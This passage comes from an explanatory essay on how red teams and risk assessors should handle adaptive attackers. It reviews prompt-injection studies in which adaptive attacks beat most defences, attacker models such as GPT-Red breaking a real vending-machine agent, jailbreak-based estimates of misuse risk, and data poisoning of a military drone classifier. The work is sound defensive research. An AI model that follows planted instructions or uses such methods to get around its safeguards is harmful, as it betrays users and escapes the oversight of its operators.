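|---|---|---|---|---|
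| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (added wording) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added wording) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The two defences based on added wording had the largest reversals. On one model, the fixed attack succeeded 1% of the time against Spotlighting and 4% against Prompt Sandwiching, while the search attack succeeded 99% of the time against both. The search attack's success rate reached at least 95% on three of the four models. The exception was GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting cut it from 75% to 47%.

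A score of 0% on the fixed test was barely informative for GPT-5 Mini, because the defences with that score had adaptive rates ranging from 47% to 81%. The fixed test was more informative for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two defences that scored 0% also had the two lowest adaptive rates, but those rates were still 71% and 89%. PIGuard, the most resistant of the detectors, also cut the share of normal tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%.

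The people in the competition did even better than the search program. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the program had only one run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### What a low score on old attacks means

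These experiments measure the probability that an attempted attack succeeds. They show that a defender who estimates this probability from old attacks can be very wrong.

These experiments don't show which attacks real opponents choose. Nasr and colleagues assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, and they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how much work that would take. An attacker who avoids work, like the mass attackers described earlier, might give up long before the 800th query or never start.

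The twelve defences are not a random sample either. Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent fixes its plan before reading untrusted text, because their attacks were bound to fail against these systems in most of the scenarios. Although such systems can do fewer kinds of task, leaving them out makes the average defence look weaker than it is.

The results change the drone example. Suppose the unit's repair stops every camouflage pattern that the red team tried, but a newly designed pattern is still 90% as effective as the original (an invented figure). Camouflage would then do 5.4 units of damage, more than the 5 units from poisoned labels. An opponent who wants to do the most damage would repaint his vehicles rather than poison labels. The assessors would have been right that he would probably choose camouflage, but their forecast of 1.4 units of remaining damage would be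 far too low. He would switch to poisoning labels only if new patterns were less than about 83% as effective as the original.

An adaptive opponent can therefore stay within a category of attack that the red team has already tested. Whether this counts as a change of attack depends on how finely the assessors divide their list. If they score "camouflage" as a single item, a successful test of one pattern may lead them to cross off all the others.

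### Newer models, stronger attackers

By 2026 the leading models had become much better at resisting old attacks. AI4I (2026), an Italian AI research institute, tried jailbreak templates that rely on tricks such as ciphers and role-play. The templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts against each model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks that rewrote themselves after a refusal, usually within one or two revisions.

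Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 prompt-injection attempts against 13 models. Some attempts succeeded against every model, and success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues warn that these are not real-world attack frequencies, partly because participants could see more of the agent's work than most attackers can.

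OpenAI later replayed attacks from this competition against a newer model, GPT-5.6, and all of them failed. It also ran a more demanding test using GPT-Red, an attacking model it had trained against defending models, rewarding the attacker for successful attacks and the defenders for resisting them (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). In the competition's scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time.

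That is a low rate for an adaptive attacker, but GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. OpenAI had held back the strongest half of those attacks and several kinds of task from training. On these, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, depending on the test, although scoring mistakes account for some of the failures. A red team that only replayed the old human attacks would have found no failures.

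Google DeepMind found a similar gap in its own models. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, write that attacks from the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models. They built a new attacker from 16 agents that share notes and can make up to 320 attempts in each scenario. When Gemini 4 Argon ran the agents, the attack succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon itself in 34% of 100 scenarios.

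Even an adaptive test can misleadingly find no successful attacks if the attacker is too weak. In Google DeepMind's main comparison of attackers, three older Gemini models ran the same attack agents against Gemini 4 Argon, and none succeeded in any scenario within 150 attempts. Against the same defence, Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34% with its full budget.

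Kurakin and colleagues switched off the Gemini models' usual safeguards, and their attacker tried to trigger harmless but unrelated actions. A model might follow a planted instruction to record a blood pressure reading and still refuse to delete the user's files. Their 34% therefore measures whether the model can ignore planted instructions, and the success rate of harmful attacks on the finished product may well be lower.

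Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 are among the best a laboratory has reported. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attacks failed in all 129 browser scenarios. In a broader test by the security company Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model. These are real improvements, but Gemini 4 Argon's results also looked nearly perfect until Google DeepMind tried its strongest attacker.

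### Defences that survive

Adaptive attacks don't always make a defence useless. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on a range of defences. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on one small model and by 11.5 percentage points on another. These increases are serious, but far smaller than the one Nasr and colleagues found. SecurityWeek reported that when Google tested its defences for an older model, Gemini 2.0, adaptive attacks did better than the original attacks in 16 of 24 cases.

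Protection can also vary between kinds of attack. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026) tested a guard for AI agents by letting the attacker redesign its attacks around the finished guard. The guard reduced the success rate of attacks on private data from 43.3% to 8.3%. In the hardest category, attacks that tamper with what a task is supposed to do, it reduced the rate only from 53.3% to 43.3%. An average over all categories would hide the weakness an opponent is most likely to use.

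The defences that hold up best tend to restrict what an attacker can achieve even after fooling the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences for keeping secrets against an attacker that revised its methods over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only an ordinary program that checked each answer before delivery held, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

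Other systems check each action against fixed rules before an agent takes it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, point out that most of the evidence for these systems comes from fixed attacks, which also made the earlier defences look strong. They tested one such system, Progent, on a small model. Progent cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written with the defence in mind succeeded only 2.6% of the time. But they tried only one adaptive template, so a determined attacker might still do much better.

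A rule that forbids an agent from sending money to strangers works no matter how cleverly an attacker phrases the request. For the same reason, a low likelihood score is safer when it is based on something the attacker can't get around, such as a lack of access, than when it is based on the attacker's past failures.

### Do the attackers change methods?

OpenAI's training records come closest to showing an attacker adapt as a defender fixes its weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tracked the attacker's success rate while the attacker and defender trained against each other. The rate fell as the defender learned to resist a successful strategy, then rose again when the attacker switched to another. Simple tricks appeared early in training and more elaborate ones only later.

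The argument for adaptation predicts this sequence, and the setting meets its premises almost by design. The attacker has no goal but success, gets immediate feedback, and loses little by trying something new. OpenAI's records therefore confirm the mechanism but can't show how often people behave this way.

In early runs against a single defender, this attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI then trained it against several defenders with different strengths, which encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. When an early version produced attacks against each of nine models, those attacks often failed on the other eight. The best attack depended on the model it targeted, so a single ranking of attacks would have been wrong for at least some of the nine.

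### Opponents with fewer chances

A military opponent rarely gets hundreds of attempts without risk. Each failed camouflage pattern could lose him a vehicle, and the defender may learn what he is trying to do. The number of attempts greatly affects the success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a strong attack in Gray Swan's test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100.

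If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. The actual figure at 100 attempts is lower, which suggests that attacks kept failing in some scenarios however often the attacker tried. The results of a 100-attempt test would greatly overstate the danger from an opponent who gets only one or two attempts. A defence that eventually fails can still be useful against such an opponent. In one task from the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, MELON's hidden check cut the share of successful attempts against Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning switched on, from 11.1% to 0.4%.

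An opponent with few attempts at a target can compensate by practising on a copy, but how well this works depends on how closely the copy resembles the target. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) designed attacks on small, freely available models that did not work when tried on GPT-5. Attacks designed by querying GPT-5 directly succeeded about 5% of the time. But in the public competition, Dziemian and colleagues found some general strategies that worked on several model families and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

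OpenAI also tried GPT-Red on a real target, an AI agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but incomplete knowledge of the agent's model and software. After many attempts in the simulation, it achieved all three of its goals on the real machine, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. A state that captured a drone could practise on the drone itself, which is better than a simulation, and the drone's owner would not see the attempts.

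Keeping the defence secret may help less than denying the opponent access to the model. MELON depends on a check that the attacker doesn't know, yet Nasr and colleagues' search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time on one model without any information about the defence. Full knowledge of the defence raised the success rate to 95%. The attacker without that knowledge could still query the defended system and see the results. An enemy of the drone unit could do that only if he had a drone or a good copy of its classifier.

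All these experiments also start after the attacker's material has reached the model. This is realistic for prompt injection, because anyone can send an email. But the opponent needs an accomplice at the labelling company before he can poison the drone unit's training labels, so a test that starts with the accomplice in place would overstate his chance of success.

### What is known about battlefield systems

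There is little direct evidence about military systems. DARPA started a programme called SABER to build a red team for AI on the battlefield. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) explains that researchers demonstrated most attacks in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could access the model's internals. DARPA's description of the programme adds that nobody has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

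Laboratory results may overstate the danger, because mud, distance and changing light can spoil a carefully designed pattern. They may also leave out dangers that arise only when an opponent combines several methods. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, said researchers had not fully explored such combinations. According to DARPA, he also said there was no well-developed way to assess the AI systems already in use on the battlefield.

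SABER's plans address several differences between a laboratory and a battlefield. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two test systems: a ground vehicle with colour cameras and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and a drone with colour and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider how an attack affects more than one sensor. Paint that hides a truck from the drone's colour camera may not hide the heat of the truck's engine from the thermal camera, so a second sensor could make camouflage much harder without any change to the classifier.

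DARPA also plans to give the red team different amounts of information about the systems and compare the results. This would help measure how much secrecy protects a system, which tests on commercial language models can only suggest. In February 2026, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that the defence company BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract to develop attack techniques and tools for the programme (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026).

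## Do the objections to terrorism risk assessment apply to AI risk assessment?

A red team can test whether an attack on an AI system works. To estimate the risk, an assessor also has to predict how often people will try it, and critics of the 2006 bioterrorism assessment objected to experts fixing such numbers in advance. Since 2025, several groups have nevertheless begun to estimate the risks of advanced AI with methods from nuclear engineering. Much of this work concerns misuse, where an attacker uses an AI system to harm someone, for instance by having it write malicious software. In these cases, the defender is either the company that makes the system or the victim.

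Governments have created a demand for these estimates. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the European Union's Code of Practice asks developers of the most advanced models to estimate and model systemic risks using "state of the art" methods, but does not define the term. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, meaning those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Both largely leave the choice of method open, so the methods researchers propose now may become standard.

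### A likelihood level for every path to harm

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, is the proposal closest to the nuclear original. In its framework, PRA for AI, assessors go through a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to the outside world and the parts of society it could affect, and describe paths from each that could end in harm. They give every path one of six severity levels and one of nine likelihood levels. The top likelihood level covers odds from 1:1 to 1:10, and the bottom level anything rarer than one in a trillion. A table then converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

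To estimate a likelihood, assessors break the path into steps. Wisakanto and colleagues give a simplified example:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{capability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{capability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

The middle factor depends on an attacker's decision. Assessors estimate it from evidence and judgement, so nothing in the formula changes it when the developer adds a safeguard. But assessors record the existing safeguards before they start, so their estimate applies to a particular defence, much as Ezell and von Winterfeldt proposed for terrorism. Organisations are also supposed to decide in advance what will trigger a reassessment. Wisakanto and colleagues mention major model updates, newly discovered exploits and scheduled reviews as examples. They don't mention new safeguards, but an organisation could add them.

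The broad levels make the framework less vulnerable to displacement than the formula suggests. The drone unit's likelihood scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would all fall in the top level. If its damage estimates of 6, 5 and 4 also shared a severity level, the three attacks would have the same risk level. The overall risk level is the highest of any path, so repairing the camouflage weakness would not lower it. This is correct if the opponent would switch attacks, because it could still poison the labels. However, the unit could not use these levels to decide which attack to test first.

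This protection fails if assessors rate the alternative path several levels lower. Suppose they give it a likelihood of one in 10,000 because attackers have always had an easier option. Once the defender closes that option, the reason for the rating no longer holds, but the rating stays the same until someone revises it.

### Nine models of cyber attack

The research organisation SaferAI has produced actual numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models, ranging from amateurs who send fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. Each model estimates yearly damage from four factors:

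$$\text{yearly damage} = N \times f \times P(\text{success}) \times D$$

Here $N$ is the number of attackers, $f$ is the number of attempts each makes in a year, and $D$ is the damage from a successful attempt. Murray and colleagues first estimated these factors for attackers who get no significant help from AI. They then used scores on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) to estimate how each factor would change as AI improves. One benchmark consists of hacking puzzles and the other of real software flaws.

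The number of attackers in these models therefore depends on the ability of AI but not on the defence, because the experts estimated $N$ for different benchmark scores and not for different levels of protection. The National Research Council committee's objection applies almost unchanged to $N$ and $f$.

Nine cybersecurity experts, out of 43 invited, provided estimates for one of the models, which covers ransomware attacks on small companies. (Ransomware attackers lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment.) The experts discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. This took too much work to repeat for the other eight models, so Murray and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented experts. One human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

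When both groups estimated values for the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. As a result, the humans' estimate of how much AI would increase total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The humans also disagreed with one another much more about quantities than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 1, as Murray and colleagues point out. But two of the three quantities, the number of attackers and the number of attempts, depend on attackers' decisions, so the estimates were least consistent for the values most affected by adaptation.

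Jackson, Murray, Wisakanto and colleagues also warn that simulated experts are AI models built in the same way as the systems they assess, so they may share a bias that nobody can detect without real data to compare their estimates with.

Murray and colleagues accept that attackers, defenders and police "react and adapt to one another". Their example is the ransomware group Cl0p, which used to encrypt and steal its victims' data but now increasingly just steals it. They conclude that people will have to update risk models constantly and replace some of them. They say they did not model defenders' reactions in similar detail because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster, but the models could easily be extended to include those reactions.

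Lowering the probability of success to reflect a better defence would be easy, but allowing for attackers who move from one of the nine models to another would be harder. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 gangs each make ten attempts a year on small companies. If 10% succeed and each success does $1 million of damage, the yearly damage is $100 million. Better defences halve that success rate, so the model's estimate falls to $50 million. Attempts on large companies succeed only 0.8% of the time, but each success does $10 million of damage, an average of $80,000 per attempt. If the gangs' income is proportional to the damage, large companies are now the better target, because the average damage from an attempt on a small company has fallen from $100,000 to $50,000. If all the gangs switch, the yearly damage is $80 million, so the defences have reduced it by only $20 million rather than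 the estimated $50 million.

The models handle switching better within a single attack. When any of several techniques would complete a step and the attacker can try them all, Murray and colleagues calculate the chance that at least one works. If two techniques have independent chances of 50% and 40%, the step succeeds 70% of the time. Blocking the first reduces this to 40%, but an assessor who had scored only that technique would have expected the step to become impossible. The calculation includes the attacker's alternatives, so nobody has to predict which one the attacker will choose.

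The nine models also leave out the AI developer's safeguards. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities, since determined people can currently get past safeguards. A developer therefore can't use the models to estimate how much damage better safeguards would prevent. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance that an attacker gains access.

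### Paying people to get past the safeguards

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a developer could estimate that missing factor. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Theirs is about an invented company whose AI assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The company trains the assistant to refuse dangerous requests, screens its inputs and outputs, and bans suspicious users. It then pays a red team to get the assistant to answer a set of harmful requests, and records how long this takes.

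The company uses the results to calculate the yearly risk:

$$R = a\,D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

In this formula, $a$ is the number of attempts a year, $D$ is the damage from a successful one, $f_T(t)$ describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and $p(t)$ is the chance of success after time $t$. Safeguards change $p(t)$ by making the work take longer. If a novice needs 100 days with an unprotected assistant, and getting past the safeguards takes another 100, his chance of success after 200 days is what it would otherwise have been after 100.

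Suppose that 20 novices a year make an attempt, half of them are willing to spend 100 days and one in ten is willing to spend 200. Anyone who finishes the work has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, there is one successful attack a year on average. With them, there are 0.2. (These figures are invented too.)

This method calculates the probability of success. The company measures how hard its safeguards are to evade and recalculates the risk when they change. The red team also keeps working after the assistant's release, searching the internet and black markets for new ways past the safeguards, as a real attacker would. Of the three proposals, this one comes closest to what the critics of static scores want.

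The number of attempts is still an input, and Clymer and colleagues keep it fixed. They call the calculation a "toy model" and say that some of their assumptions are false, although a developer can make all of them cautious. A fixed number of attempts is cautious if good safeguards discourage people from trying, but not if a weakness attracts them.

Clymer and colleagues simulate what happens when someone releases a universal jailbreak, a method that gets any question past the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to rise above the acceptable limit, so a company that responds within one month is in time. But they assume that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people attempt an attack or when they start. In the invented example, losing the safeguards raises the number of successful attacks from 0.2 to one a year. If news of the jailbreak also triples the number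 of attempts, successful attacks rise to three a year. A patient attacker could also do all the work that needs no AI first, wait for a jailbreak to ask his questions, and finish sooner than in the simulation.

The argument also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it excludes governments and organised groups. It covers only one path to harm, and the company relies on experts to judge that the assistant can't raise the risk much through any other. An attacker who finds the protected path too slow has a reason to look for one that the experts missed.

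### Accidents and attacks

Probabilistic risk assessment suits accidents better than attacks, because nobody chooses an accident in response to the defence. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, separates mistakes by an AI system from misuse by a hostile user. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent that runs a power grid overloads a transmission line and burns it out because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. If engineers give the agent the maintenance records, no adversary responds by looking for another way to make the line fail. Shah and colleagues expect testing and other standard safety engineering to reduce the risk of such mistakes drastically.

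Even for accidents, PRA requires a list of the ways a system can fail. Wisakanto and colleagues explain that engineers can estimate the reliability of a power network by combining the failure rates of its transformers, breakers and lines, but they can't divide a modern AI model into parts like these. Jackson and colleagues add that language models operate in open-ended settings, where nobody can list every failure in advance.

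Wisakanto and colleagues also consider AI systems that find new paths to failure themselves, for example by meeting their objectives in ways their designers did not anticipate. They compare assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. Such a failure has no human attacker, but it poses the same problem as terrorism does for risk assessment, because the system may find another path after engineers close the first. PRA for AI has no formula for this, so assessors have to imagine new paths themselves, using tests and structured lists of hazards, and repeat the exercise as the system changes.

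### How AI threats differ from terrorism

The experts who assessed bioterrorism had very few attacks to learn from. Attempts to misuse AI are much more common, and red teams can produce many thousands more, so a developer can measure how often a safeguard fails. Data on real attackers are poorer. Murray and colleagues note that criminals seldom reveal their failures and that victims often hide attacks to protect their reputations. According to Jackson and colleagues, databases of software flaws don't normally record whether AI played a part. The catastrophes that most concern legislators have never happened, so the objection that there are too few past cases applies to them as strongly as it did to bioterrorism.

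Attackers also risk less when they probe an AI system's defences. Someone who tests airport security with a hidden weapon may go to prison, while someone who tests a chatbot may only lose an account. An attacker who has downloaded a model can practise on it without anyone noticing. Two premises of the argument for adaptation, that the attacker notices the defence and can readily switch to another attack, are therefore more likely to hold for AI than for terrorism. Developers can make probing harder with identity checks and bans. The company in Clymer and colleagues' example uses a separate red team to measure how much time bans add.

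AI changes quickly, so any fixed estimate becomes less accurate. GPT-4o, a leading model in May 2024, solved 12.5% of the hacking puzzles in one of SaferAI's two benchmarks. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55%. Assessments made every two years, as they are for bioterrorism, could have missed the whole increase. SaferAI's estimates for "state of the art" AI date from October 2025, so they already describe weaker systems than today's attackers can use. Jackson and colleagues held a workshop with 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the field had the resources to keep its risk models up to date.

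AI assessors' biggest advantage is that developers can pay people to stage many of the attacks. Shah and colleagues recommend giving the red team extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may work much harder. The resulting success rate is deliberately cautious and shouldn't be read as a forecast. They also say that researchers still need to work out how red-team results relate to overall risk. Part of the difficulty is that red teamers are paid to attack, so their results don't show how many people would attack unpaid. Red teams also can't simulate some attackers. Murray and colleagues don't think anyone could run a realistic experiment on how much AI helps a leading state's spies.

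Repairs reach AI systems faster than they reach airports. A company that runs its AI on its own servers can update the safeguards for every user at once, and the company in Clymer and colleagues' example does so every 24 hours. But a repair may stop only the known version of an attack, a new model may need new repairs, and the company can't update copies that people have already downloaded. The likelihood of any particular jailbreak can therefore change within days, but the likelihood that somebody will find a jailbreak changes more slowly, so assessors who want a lasting score should estimate that instead.

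These differences have weakened the objection to estimating whether an attack will succeed, because developers can often measure that. The objection to estimating whether anyone will attempt it still stands, and easy probing and rapid change make it stronger. How much this matters depends on the decision. A developer who has to show that a system is safe enough can assume a very large number of attempts. A developer comparing two safeguards against the same attack doesn't need to estimate $a$ if it is the same for both, because it cancels out of the comparison. Guessing $a$ does the most harm when only one of the safeguards would drive attackers elsewhere.

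### Why publish numbers that may be wrong?

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts see exactly where they disagree and improve the estimates together, which they can't do with verbal ratings alone. Their own results include a problem that a rating of "moderate risk" would have hidden. In two of the nine models (espionage by leading states and ransomware attacks on large companies), the AI of October 2025 appeared to reduce the expected damage. Murray and colleagues traced this partly to the simulated experts, who gave narrower ranges than the original estimates and so lowered the average.

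For the same reason, they advise against basing decisions on the exact figures yet, but they think the models can already help people rank risks. Jackson and colleagues similarly suggest that two models may give very different damage figures and still rank the same safeguards as most valuable, and they regard such agreement as a good sign.

Agreement among models on a safeguard is a good sign only if the models differ in how they treat the attacker. If they all assume a fixed number of attempts, they can all lead to the same wrong safeguard, just as the experts' fixed probabilities led to the wrong countermeasure in the example of agents X and Y.

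Jackson and colleagues describe one method that could avoid this, the Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which probabilities depend on which others. An analyst can include defences in the diagram, and an arrow from the defence to the attacker's choice would make $P(i \mid d)$ part of the calculation. Standard networks can't contain loops, so they can't directly represent a long exchange in which each side keeps responding to the other. They can represent a single response, which is all a Stackelberg game requires. Representing more rounds requires a new copy of the variables for each period and estimates of all the extra probabilities.

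The number of relationships between variables also grows quickly, from 10 pairs among five variables to 45 among ten. Most current models treat the variables as independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection. Cox made much the same objection to the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula in 2008. Murray and colleagues partly address it by making each step's chance of success depend on the previous step and on the AI's benchmark score.

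None of these methods helps with an attack that nobody has listed. Participants in the workshop thought that many current estimates might be lower bounds, since they cover only some scenarios. A regulator who wants to know that a risk is below some limit needs an upper bound. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

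## How should a red team choose its tests?

A red team has to choose its next test with whatever it knows now. The arguments and evidence so far suggest a procedure with six steps:

1. List the possible attacks, with what the opponent would need for each and what he would gain.
2. For every defence under consideration, estimate how likely he would be to choose each attack once that defence is in place.
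3. Test the attack whose repair would lower the total expected damage most, counting the attacks he would switch to.
4. After each repair, score the list again and repeat the old attacks.
5. Keep part of the budget for attacks with low ratings, and let some testers choose their own route.
6. Record how much effort each successful attack took.

Nobody seems to have tried the whole procedure against real opponents, but researchers have tested several of the steps separately.

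### What the opponent needs and gains

Lists of attacks usually group them by technique. To predict how an opponent will switch between attacks, a red team also has to write down what each attack requires (access, equipment, people, time) and what the opponent would gain from it. The drone unit can then check whether its opponent is likely to meet these requirements, for instance by investigating the labelling company's staff and counting its own lost drones.

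Variants that require different resources should have separate entries. The camouflage pattern that the unit already knows about requires only paint, but a new pattern that still works after the repair probably requires a captured drone to practise on.

The list should also include combinations of attacks. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), a theoretical work on AI in finance, assumes that effort, sophistication and risk of detection count against an attack. In its model, the worst case for the defender is a moderate campaign that combines several methods, because that gives the attacker the most for his effort. Organisations should therefore reward red teams for finding broad attacks that take little effort. For the drone unit, this might mean testing slightly altered paint together with a few poisoned labels.

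### One column for each defence

The table below replaces the single likelihood score with one likelihood for each defence. As in the adversarial risk analysis, the opponent sees the unit's repairs and picks the most damaging attack he can carry out. There is still a 30% chance that he has an accomplice and a 20% chance that he can tamper with updates. The table adds a 25% chance (also invented, and independent of the other two) that he has a captured drone, which would let him design a new camouflage pattern 90% as effective as the old one.

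| Attack, and what he needs | Damage | No new defence | Known pattern repaired | Known and new patterns repaired | Known pattern repaired, labels checked | Known pattern repaired, updates verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known camouflage pattern (paint) | 6 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New camouflage pattern (captured drone) | 5.4 | 0% | 25% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Poisoned labels (accomplice) | 5 | 0% | 22.5% | 30% | 0% | 22.5% |
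| Tampered update (access to deliveries) | 4 | 0% | 10.5% | 14% | 15% | 0% |
| No useful attack | 0 | 0% | 42% | 56% | 60% | 52.5% |
| **Expected damage** | | **6** | **2.90** | **2.06** | **1.95** | **2.48** |

Repairing the known pattern clearly comes first. After that, new patterns account for the largest share of the remaining damage, 1.35 units compared with 1.13 from poisoned labels. A team that multiplied likelihood by damage and tested whatever scored highest would therefore work on new patterns next.

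But checking the labels lowers the total further, to 1.95 units instead of 2.06. An opponent who can no longer use a new pattern may still have an accomplice who can poison the labels, which does almost as much damage. An opponent who planned to poison the labels is left with only the tampered update, which he probably can't manage. The team has to compare the totals because a ranking within one column doesn't account for what the opponent would try next.

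The two totals are close, so the choice depends on the estimates. If the chance of a captured drone is above about 27%, new patterns become the better test. The unit only needs to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, and a wrong judgement makes little difference when the chance is close to it.

### After each repair

If the unit checks the labels, the expected damage is then 1.95. Repairing the weakness to new patterns would lower that to 0.80, and verifying the updates only to 1.35, so the weakness to new patterns comes next.

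Test results also change the table. If the testers design a new pattern in an afternoon without access to a drone, the opponent doesn't need access either, and the 25% in the table is far too low.

Red teams need to repeat old attacks because repairs don't always last. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) cites research in which further training disrupted a language model's earlier safety training. *RvB* (2026), which describes an automated contest between an attacking and a defending system, measures whether repairs last by checking each new version of the defence against successful attacks from the current and earlier rounds.

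US defence guidance supports repeated testing. The Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) includes continuous and adversarial testing among its methods. A cyber testing manual that took effect in February 2026 requires tests to continue through fielding and later updates (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the department's test office, gives similar advice and also calls for independent evidence. A scheduled retest is a convenient time to consider where the opponent will go next, which is a separate task from repeating the test.

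A red team needs more than a separate office to be independent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* borrows three conditions from banking: the team must be able to find the attacks, must not answer to the people deploying the system, and must have the authority to block deployment. The team also needs enough staff. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which wrote the Department of Defense's 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, lost about half its staff in May 2025, according to War on the Rocks.

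### A reserve for attacks with low ratings

A team that always works from the top of its list may never reach the bottom. Majumdar and Chavan show mathematically why this matters. Suppose there are $N$ open attacks, and in every round of testing the team has at least a chance $\epsilon$ of finding each one that is still open. If repairs work and last, then

$$P(\text{some attack is still open after } t \text{ rounds}) \le N(1-\epsilon)^t.$$

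The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the team eventually closes every attack on the list. If the team never tries the attacks at the bottom, $\epsilon$ is zero for them and the guarantee no longer holds.

A small reserve works slowly, though, and an opponent who is ready now won't wait for it. With ten open attacks and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, the formula guarantees a 95% chance that all ten are closed only after 51 rounds, or after 24 if the chance of finding each is 20%. If new attacks keep appearing, the team will eventually close each one, but at least one may always be open.

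The team should therefore use the reserve for attacks that are rated low only because nobody has seen them yet or because opponents have had an easier option. It can skip low-rated attacks that are harmless or out of the opponent's reach. For this to work, assessors have to write the reason beside each rating, which takes one extra line.

Mishra (2026), in *VCAO*, instead uses a reserve to follow up on discoveries. His system searches for flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and when it finds one, it searches similar code. Without this follow-up search, it found about 10% less on the same budget, weighted by severity. The drone unit could similarly try variations on any camouflage pattern that works.

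### Letting testers choose their own route

Some of the best evidence for giving testers freedom comes from ordinary software. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022), students looked for flaws in a medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. They found an average of 2.22 flaws an hour when they explored freely, compared with 0.69 when they followed test cases they had written from a security standard.

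The scripted tests found at least one flaw in each of the nine categories that the study's techniques could cover, while free exploration found flaws in seven. Each approach also found flaws that the other missed. A red team that abandoned its list would probably find more weaknesses but overlook whole types of them.

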